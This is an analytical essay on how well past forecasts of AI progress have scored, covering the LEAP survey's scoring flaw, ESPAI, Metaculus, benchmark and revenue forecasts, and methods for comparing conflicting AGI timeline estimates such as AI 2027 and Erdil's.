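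The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a panelist's best-scoring answer could be from what she believes. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 13 to do so by mistake if it doesn't. She therefore expects an average of 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 votes, about 21, or 37% of the panel. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, for which the best answer is the average she expects, so she should write 37% although she believes 23%.

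The same arithmetic can convert the published average of 23% back into a probability of rapid progress. If experts expected the panel to vote perfectly, that probability would be 23%. If they expected 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" when it had happened and 10% when it hadn't, it would be about 16%. If they expected 90% and 20% instead, it would be about 4%. The survey didn't ask panelists how reliable they thought the panel would be, so we can't tell which conversion is right.

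Many panelists probably didn't do any such calculation. The question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel said he had mistaken it for a question about which scenario would win the most votes, so the published 23% averages answers to at least two different questions.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. In discussion with titotal, the institute's researchers defended the design, saying that they could score it, whereas people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true. They also argued that asking about the panel prevents one stubborn member from reporting only his own fixed view, and that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal agreed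 that the rest of the report stood, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions concerned AI progress as a whole.

titotal recommends asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and separately for the chance that each will get the most votes. The organiser can score the second answer in 2030, and by comparing the two she can learn how far each person trusts the panel. She could also ask what share of the panel would agree with the respondent if progress did turn out to be rapid.

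A vote works better for a date distribution if the panel votes yes or no each year on whether one defined milestone has arrived, and the majority decides. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence is close to this form, because its outcome depends on whether most panelists agree that it exists. Each vote gives the outcome for one deadline, so the organiser can apply the review-date score every year.

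## How past date forecasts about AI have turned out

Some AI forecasts can now be checked because the milestones have arrived or their deadlines have passed. The checks are few and small. Most score a probability or a quantity at one date, because few forecasters recorded a full probability distribution over dates.

### The 2016 survey after six years

In the 2016 ESPAI survey, machine-learning researchers made forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore (2023) judged which of these tasks AI had done by February 2023. He used the median answers of respondents who had given years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it in under a year, so he compared forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly shown 6.5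 years after it.

By his count AI had done ten tasks, and the forecasts had implied about nine. The average Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 scored by answering 50% to everything. To test whether the researchers had the pace wrong, he lengthened every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.27. Shortening every wait by the same factor worsened it to 0.29.

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last stated probability, so a task with a 10% date at 5 years and a 50% date at 10 years counted as 10% between those dates. He warned that this was unfair to the researchers, but interpolating linearly between the stated dates instead changes little, giving 9.2 expected arrivals and a Brier score of 0.22.

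Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that had arrived, would also have scored about 0.21, although a forecaster would have needed hindsight to choose 31%. The researchers did have some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. That figure depends on the particular shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of the interpolated forecasts is 0.27. But the researchers' overconfidence cancelled out what they gained from ranking the tasks. For example, they put about 80% on AI beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds, which Levermore judged it had not done.

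His judgements are also open to dispute. He estimated that between 7 and 15 of the tasks had been done. After publication he changed his mind about two of them, StarCraft and explaining a game-playing program's moves. That alone moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to Rethink Priorities, the research group that published the post.

### The same survey after ten years

Levermore left out the respondents who had given probabilities for set years, because their shortest horizon was ten years. That horizon passed in mid-2026. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers in both formats for all 32 tasks, so both can now be scored on the same date. The table shows nine of these tasks. It again interpolates linearly between the dates, and assigns 90% to any task whose 90% date has passed.

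| Task | Chance by mid-2026, asked for probabilities | Chance by mid-2026, asked for dates | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 90% | Done by 2023 (Levermore) |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 50% | 90% | Done by 2023 (Levermore) |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | 50% | Done by 2023 (Levermore) |
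| Explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman | 30% | 50% | Done by 2023 (Levermore) |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 25% | 65% | Done since; chatbots do this routinely |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | 65% | Done since; chatbots do this for the major languages |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | 7% | Done since; AI now proves famous open conjectures |
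| Handle telephone banking without annoying customers more than people do | 40% | 90% | Disputable |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 40% | 90% | Disputable |

The answers given as probabilities implied that about 13 of the 32 tasks would be achieved by mid-2026, and the answers given as dates implied about 18. Levermore's ten tasks are still achieved, and the essay, the translation and the Putnam competition bring the total to 13. If none of the other 19 had been achieved, the answers given as probabilities would have the better Brier score, at 0.25 compared with 0.30 for the dates.

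That assumption is almost certainly too strict. Counting telephone banking and the Atari task as done changes the scores to 0.26 for the probability format and 0.25 for the date format, so two debatable judgements out of 32 are enough to change which format scores better. The medians are also uncertain because few people answered each question. Grace and colleagues report that between 24 and 52 people considered each task, and only about half of them answered in each format.

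### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest known miss concerns mathematics. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers estimated when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the group's 50% date as 2050. In the December 2024 round, the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecast had moved about four years later, but AI reached the milestone less than two years after that round.

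On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Todd had already reported in September that OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Either event puts the milestone's arrival in 2026.

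| Survey | 50% date | Miss | Pinball loss | Forecast wait ÷ actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2050 | 24 years | 0.5 × 24 = 12 | 27 ÷ 3 = 9 |
| 2024 | 2054 | 28 years | 0.5 × 28 = 14 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 |

The loss of 12 years scores only the median. Judging the whole distribution also requires the probability the group gave to arrival within three years. With a constant hazard, a median wait of 27 years implies about a 2.5% chance of arrival each year, and a chance of 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%, within three years. If a calibrated forecaster had given 7% to each of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, we would expect about three to have arrived by now. Readers notice the Riemann hypothesis because it is famous and came early, and checking a forecast chosen for those reasons makes any group look bad.

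A single milestone still helps to compare forecasters. If a forecaster had given 28% to the same three years, the outcome would favor that forecast over the group's by 4 to 1. Few such people are on record. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027, and he names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress, in July 2025.

Other forecasts of nearly the same event used different wording. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel about AI solving *or substantially assisting in solving* a Millennium problem, and the median expert gave 60% by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard, that implies a 50% chance by around 2037, eleven years after the event instead of 24. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its seventeen forecasters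 had a median of December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end, so the Riemann proof may not count for that question. The forecasters who looked least surprised had partly answered an easier question, and a forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will find a proof can still score badly because of when the journal publishes it.

The 2016 survey's forecasts for mathematics had similar problems. Its combined curves put the 50% date for the Putnam competition almost 34 years away, in 2050, and for autonomously producing theorems fit for the top journals more than 43 years away. These were the two latest dates among the 32 tasks. In the 2023 round, the 50% date for such theorems was 2045, only 22 years away.

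### Metaculus on its own record

Metaculus scored the forecasts on its resolved AI questions, of which 64 had yes-or-no answers and 88 had a date or quantity as the answer. It compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to users with good records, and then extremises the combined forecast (moves it further towards certainty).

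Metaculus rescaled the range of possible answers to each of the 88 questions to run from 0 to 1, so that CRPS values can be compared across questions.

| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Dates and quantities, CRPS (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| Dates and quantities, log score as Metaculus displays it (higher is better) | 0.969 | 0.842 | – |

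Extremising helped on the yes-or-no questions and hurt on the others. Both CRPS and the log score, which Metaculus displays with higher numbers as better, favour the Community Prediction on dates and quantities.

The two combinations are close on CRPS and further apart on the log score. Metaculus replied to the commenter that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that extremising narrowed curves that were already too narrow. CRPS on this scale can't exceed 1, so making a very bad forecast a little narrower barely worsens its score, whereas the log score has no such limit.

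A Brier score of 0.207 is hard to interpret on its own, because even a calibrated forecaster expects 0.21 on a question to which she gives 30%. Metaculus simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to demonstrate it. Luck is much less likely to explain why the community beat the naive forecast on the other 88 questions, because resampling them gave a score as poor as the naive forecast's less than 0.1% of the time.

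This analysis is limited evidence about forecasts of AI timelines. The questions covered laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields as well as AI capabilities, and the analysis didn't separate questions about dates from questions about quantities. Metaculus averaged each forecast over the time its question was open, including the final weeks, when the answer may have been nearly obvious. It counted only resolved questions, which over-represents milestones that arrived early. Beating a uniform distribution over the permitted range is also weak evidence of skill, since a naive extrapolation of past progress would probably beat it too.

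### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A forecast of the best score on a test at the end of a year is closely related to a date forecast. The best score so far can't fall, so if AI passes the forecast level before the year ends, the date implied by the forecast was too late.

Epoch AI checked AI forecasts for 2025 from a survey of 421 people. Most respondents came through the social-media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), they answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of that period, so only the later respondents had seen that jump in AI capabilities.

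| Measure | Before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
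| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure and the usual assumption of 2–3 times growth would still have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in three areas, and it raised all three. The Brier score for those three answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three answers about one company's ratings are very weak evidence.

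People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 forecast a year of benchmark results slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone who expects benchmark scores to rise quickly can still think HLMI is far off, because she thinks benchmarks measure little of what it requires. A year of benchmark results doesn't test that belief, so accurate benchmark forecasts are only weak evidence for anyone's HLMI date.

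According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most of the groups he compared over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a yearly revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

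Only the heads of AI companies had forecast dates that were too early, and by a modest amount. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario was meant to describe the most likely course of events, which comes before the median when a distribution has a long right tail, so a somewhat slower pace was to be expected.

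The comparison is a useful corrective, but it doesn't score the forecasts, because company leaders seldom give probabilities and a reviewer has to choose which of their remarks to count and decide when each came true. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is in part reviewing his own side of the argument. He does report misses in the other direction, such as his median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now.

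In his account of the misses, it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier trend, and he often forecast halfway between the two. A probability distribution with two peaks, one for each trend, would have represented his uncertainty better than a single value in the middle.

### Eight-hour software tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is counted in hours of skilled human work. In the April and May 2026 wave of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the date when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

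The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two. Todd, who had expected six hours by the end of the year, thinks his forecast is on track.

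Taken together, the experts' two median answers imply that progress would become four or five times slower almost as soon as the year ends. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 to eight hours by the middle of 2030 means doubling about every 2.8 years. The medians may come from different people, so it is possible that no single expert expected this slowdown.

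METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon at 80% success is always shorter. If the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate since May, when it was 3.1 hours, it reached eight hours in early October 2026, after 1.4 doublings. At half that rate, it would reach eight hours in March 2027.

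Either date would come before the superforecasters' median and about three years before the experts'. If the milestone arrived in 2027, the pinball losses on the medians would be 0.5 years for superforecasters, 1.5 for experts and 5 for the public. These differences are small compared with the error on the mathematics problem, partly because the panel had a recent measurement and a known trend to extend.

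### Language models that forecast dates

Language models can also forecast dates, and anyone can ask one thousands of questions. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents FOReCAst, a benchmark built from 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions on many subjects. On a date question, the model names one day, and the software calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

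The benchmark turns the named day and the stated confidence into a bell curve centred on that day, which is narrower when the confidence is higher. The reference is a second bell curve, centred on the true date, whose width depends on how much probability Metaculus users had placed on that date just before the question resolved. If they gave it four times the density of a flat forecast, the crowd's confidence is √4 / (1 + √4), or two thirds. The score is the squared gap between the two cumulative curves, summed over all dates.

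Ordinary CRPS compares the forecast with a sharp step at the true date, and replacing that step with a wider reference curve makes the score improper. A model gets its best expected score by reporting, at each date, the average height it expects the reference curve to have, which is its own belief blurred by the width of the reference. If its belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, and the reference is always a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months, the best report has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or five months, so the benchmark rewards the model for overstating its uncertainty.

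A bell curve also gives some probability to dates already past, and it can't have a long right tail or any probability of "never". These faults have had little effect so far because the tested models' forecasts were so far off. On an error score where 1 is the worst possible, GPT-2 scored 0.99 on 26 date questions and LLaMA-7B scored 0.98 on ten. Each model's CRPS was the same as its error score. When two narrow curves lie far apart, the squared gap between their cumulative probabilities is 1 over nearly all the distance between them, so CRPS measures only that distance, regardless of the forecast's confidence.

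Yuan and colleagues tested only models released up to 2024, none with many more than seven billion parameters, and tested each one only on questions that resolved after its training data ended. These were weak models, so the results are no use for judging the date forecasts of current ones.

### One surprise counted many times

A single advance in language models made several of the 2016 tasks possible together, so the 32 tasks are not independent tests of the researchers' judgement. The ten that Levermore counted as done include answering three kinds of factual question, writing simple Python code and explaining a program's moves. He noted that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

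If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the average of n outcomes is as uncertain as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 32 tasks and a modest ρ of 0.2, that is 32 / 7.2, or between four and five independent outcomes. The number of arrivals would typically have differed from the expected nine by about two if the outcomes had been independent, and by about six with ρ at 0.2. With that much correlation, a count of ten would have been unsurprising even if the researchers' dates had been considerably too early or too late on average.

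The recent misses are also correlated. Progress on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's horizons, company revenue and the Millennium problem all came from the same few generations of models, so forecasters who expected the older trend to return gave dates that were too late for all of them. This is good evidence that they misjudged the pace since 2024, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts are habitually late. The successes are correlated as well, since the Epoch AI respondents' five benchmark forecasts largely reflected one guess about how fast models would improve.

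Shared surprises also limit any comparison of ESPAI's two framings. People asked for dates gave earlier forecasts on most of the 2016 tasks, so a decade of fast progress would favour that framing on nearly all of them, and a slow decade would favour the other. Scoring 32 tasks from one decade therefore tests which framing suited that decade's pace. Neither framing has proved more accurate, and the nearly tied scores for 2026 don't show that they are equally good. A fair test would need milestones from periods when AI progressed at different speeds, and ESPAI has so far covered only one decade.

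## Comparing timeline estimates that conflict

Forecasts available in late 2026 give 2027, 2040, 2047, 2050 and 2116 as the year when machines will be able to do people's work. Track records are too short to show which forecasters to trust, so a reader first has to work out how far these dates contradict each other, since some of them answer different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

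### What to record and how to adjust

An analyst should write down six facts about each estimate before comparing any dates:

1. the event, in its exact wording
2. the conditions the forecaster took for granted
3. the question format (dates for set probabilities, or probabilities for set dates)
4. the statistic reported, which may be a median, a most likely year or a 10% date
5. how the organiser combined the answers, if more than one person gave them
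6. when the forecasters answered

She should then adjust for them in that order, because correcting a date for its question format helps little if the date is for a different event.

Differences in the event being forecast are the hardest to adjust for, because converting a forecast of one event into a forecast of another requires knowing how the forecaster connects them. But it is often clear which event is harder. If event A can't happen before event B, the probability of A by any date can't exceed the probability of B by that date. Someone who expects automated AI researchers in 2027 and someone who expects the automation of all work in 2040 may therefore hold the same beliefs. Their forecasts contradict each other only if the harder event gets the higher probability by the same date. The RAND review also separates technical capability, deployment in real organisations and the transformation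 of society, which could come years apart.

To remove a condition C, the analyst needs its probability:

F(t) = P(C) × F(t | C) + P(not C) × F(t | not C).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 55% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will. If a slowdown would rule out arrival by then, her overall chance is 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, which moves her median past the end of 2027.

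In ESPAI, the two question formats gave HLMI medians 17 years apart. Using that gap to adjust estimates for another event or group is a guess, so it is safer to compare answers given in the same format. When estimates report different statistics, the analyst should convert each one to a probability by a common date, because that probability exists even for a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen. The method of combining forecasts matters most away from the middle of the curve, where switching from the mean to the median moved ESPAI's date for a 20% probability about eleven years later.

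An old survey needs two corrections, which move its median in opposite directions. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and it has not arrived. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest moves the median from 2047 to the year when the old curve reached 55%, some time in the 2050s. However, the respondents would also have learned from three years of fast progress, and such learning moved their median 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. An analyst can calculate the first correction from the old survey, but measuring the second requires a new one.

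### A most likely year mistaken for a median

Comparing forecast dates requires knowing whether each is a most likely year or a median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI research is automated and superhuman AI follows, all within 2027. Many readers took the title as the date by which the writers thought superhuman AI more likely than not. In November 2025 the writers added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

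*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, reported when the scenario was published that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing the draft would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly. The same year was therefore the mode of one person's forecast and roughly the 20th percentile of another's.

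The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, which may have pulled the date earlier still. Suppose three stages must happen in sequence, and the waits for them are independent, each with a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale one year. The most likely length of each stage is then one year, so a writer who gives every stage its most likely length will have the story end after three years. But the total wait has a gamma distribution with shape 6, so its most likely length is five years and its median is about 5.7. All three stages finish within three years only 8% of the time, because each stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

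By November 2026 the group's own forecast had come to match the year in the title, 2027. Anyone who took 2027 to be a median in 2025 would think nothing had changed, although Kokotajlo's median had moved later and then earlier again.

### What moved the AI Futures Project

In a November post, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027, less than three months after its previous update. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of reaching a harder milestone before 2028, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They say such AI could automate all white-collar work.

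Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

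They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the automated researcher. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from the same recent estimates of how much AI helps researchers, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The filtered model also relies on a small set of simulated futures that its builders had thought least likely. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary.

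### Current estimates side by side

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a recorded conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. According to the RAND review, forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the public forecasting site Metaculus have shortened from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, which points to 2030, even for questions that require robotics. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, collects forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. It gives a 32% chance of AGI before 2028 and 55% before 2030, which puts the crowd's median around July 2029 if the probability rises evenly.

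| Estimate | Event | Condition | Question and statistic | How combined | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI: 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisturbed | Both formats; 50% date | Mean of 1,714 curves | October 2023 |
| ESPAI, FAOL: 2116 | Machines could do every occupation | None | Both formats; 50% date | Mean of 774 curves | October 2023 |
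| LEAP experts: 2050 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Chance that it happens, then dates; median | Median of experts | April–May 2026 |
| Crowd: 2029 | AGI "achieved" | None stated | Probabilities for set dates; 50% date by interpolation | Median of forecasters | June 2026 |
| AI Futures Project: 2027 | Automated researchers preferred to the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 | Each member separately | November 2026 |
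| Erdil: 2040 | "Full automation" | None stated | Median | One person | November 2026 |

The next table converts each estimate to probabilities of arrival by the same set of dates. The ESPAI figures are interpolated between the published dates for 10%, 20% and 50% probability. The LEAP figures are the panel's overall probabilities, which account for the chance it assigns to AGI not arriving this century.

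| Forecast | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | about 12% | about 17% | about 37% |
| ESPAI, FAOL | below 10% | below 10% | about 12% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | below 20% | below 20% | about 22% |
| Crowd, AGI | 32% | 55% | 78% |
| Erdil, full automation | below 50% | below 50% | about 50% |
| AI Futures Project, automated researcher | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% |
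| AI Futures Project, AI better than top experts | 35–65% | at least 35% | at least 35% |

The crowd's figures come from separate questions, so they don't quite form a distribution. AI Digest lists AGI at 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040, and no forecaster could consistently believe both. Differences of a few points between these figures aren't meaningful.

ESPAI's 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) disappears if the analyst treats them as one event, because she then has only one curve. If she treats them as separate events, a gap of 25 percentage points remains by 2040. ESPAI's data can't settle which choice is right.

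The three-year gap between ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 widens when the estimates are made more comparable. LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and its median without that condition is about 2057. LEAP's panelists gave dates, so the comparable HLMI figure is 2040, from the ESPAI respondents who also gave dates. The gap is then ten years with LEAP's condition and 17 without it. LEAP's event should also come before HLMI, since it excludes physical work and allows machines to cost up to five times as much as people. The time a panel takes to agree that AGI exists and the different mix of people may each explain some of the gap.

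Much of the 13-year gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 exists because the two dates are for different events. Patel reports Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views on the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, a difference of at least 30 percentage points. Erdil's chance before 2029 may be below 20%, because in the conversation itself he says 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to November 2029. Expressing the remaining disagreement in years would require Erdil's probabilities for an automated researcher and a definition of "full automation".

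Patel's summary also turns a probability into a prediction. Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", but in the conversation Kokotajlo calls the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and adds that it might be 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration to follow, with some uncertainty.

The crowd's estimate of 2029 and LEAP's estimate of 2057 are 28 years apart. Different definitions must explain some of the gap, because AI Digest lists a 55% chance of AGI before 2030 but only a 31% chance of a stricter milestone, AI surpassing humans in scientific research, by September 2030. However, Metaculus users gave similarly early dates to versions of AGI that include robotics, which suggests that definitions don't explain all of it. Nobody has asked the crowd LEAP's exact question, so the analyst can't say how much of the gap would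 remain if the definitions matched.

Different event definitions can't explain the conflict between the AI Futures Project's forecast and LEAP's. The project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts give a 20% chance that AI will reach a milestone set at the 90th percentile of professionals by 2039. The project therefore gives the harder event a higher probability, eleven years sooner. Part of the gap may arise because LEAP's experts answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and because their event doesn't count until a vote has been held. The project's forecast also assumes no slowdown. Removing that condition would narrow the gap, but the headline forecast doesn't include the probabilities its members give to a slowdown. The crowd gives a 29% chance of a global pause by the mid-2030s.

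### Measuring the disagreement that remains

Once two curves describe the same event under the same conditions, the analyst can measure how far apart they are by summing the squared gap over all dates:

distance = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt.

The distance between F and G, the integral of (F − G)² over all dates, is the margin by which a person who believes F expects to beat G on CRPS. At any date t she expects a penalty of F(1 − F) for her own curve and F(1 − F) + (F − G)² for G, and integrating the difference gives the distance. The formula is symmetric in F and G, so two people who disagree each expect to win by the same margin. If they agreed to pay each other according to their scores, both would expect to profit.

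In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The forecasts are easy to compare because they cover the same event, were made at the same time, and all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

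| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

This calculation assumes straight lines between these dates, with each curve starting at zero in mid-August 2026 and reaching 100% in 2100. At the start of 2028, Kokotajlo's curve is at 53% and Lifland's is at 19%, a gap of 34 points, which squared is 0.11. At the start of 2030, the curves are at 86% and 50%, and the squared gap is 0.13. The squared gap averages 0.12 over those two years, which adds 0.24 to the distance. The same calculation for every pair and period gives the following distances in years.

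| Pair | Gap between medians | To the start of 2028 | To the start of 2030 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 26 months | 0.06 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| Kokotajlo and Halstead | 14 months | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Halstead and Lifland | 12 months | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

The gap between two forecasters' medians is a poor guide to how soon events can distinguish between them. Kokotajlo and Halstead have medians about as far apart as Halstead and Lifland do, but the distance that builds up by 2030 is four times as large for the first pair as for the second. For the widest pair, Kokotajlo and Lifland, only 2% of the distance builds up by 2028 and about 10% by 2030. Most of it comes from the decades after 2030, when Kokotajlo is nearly sure that the coder has arrived and Lifland still sees a substantial chance of a long wait.

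The total also depends on the tail of Kokotajlo's distribution, which he didn't specify. If his last 10% of probability were spread evenly up to 2040 instead of 2100, the distance between his forecast and Lifland's would be 4.2 years. The figures up to 2030 would stay the same, since they use only dates inside the range each man gave.

Scoring the two forecasts in January 2028 would not tell a reader much. Even if Kokotajlo's curve is exactly right, he has only a 50% chance of leading Lifland then, because he would have the better score only if the coder had arrived by about the end of October 2027. His chance of leading rises to 66% by January 2030. If Lifland's curve is right, Lifland has an 84% chance of leading in January 2028, mostly because the coder would not have arrived yet, and a 68% chance in January 2030.

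The three men's private judgements may also differ more than these curves do. Lifland and colleagues predict when the Automated Coder will arrive partly from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder, and a doubling of the gain (the speed-up minus one) every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used the longer figure partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. Such deference is sensible, but it means the three forecasts are not fully independent.

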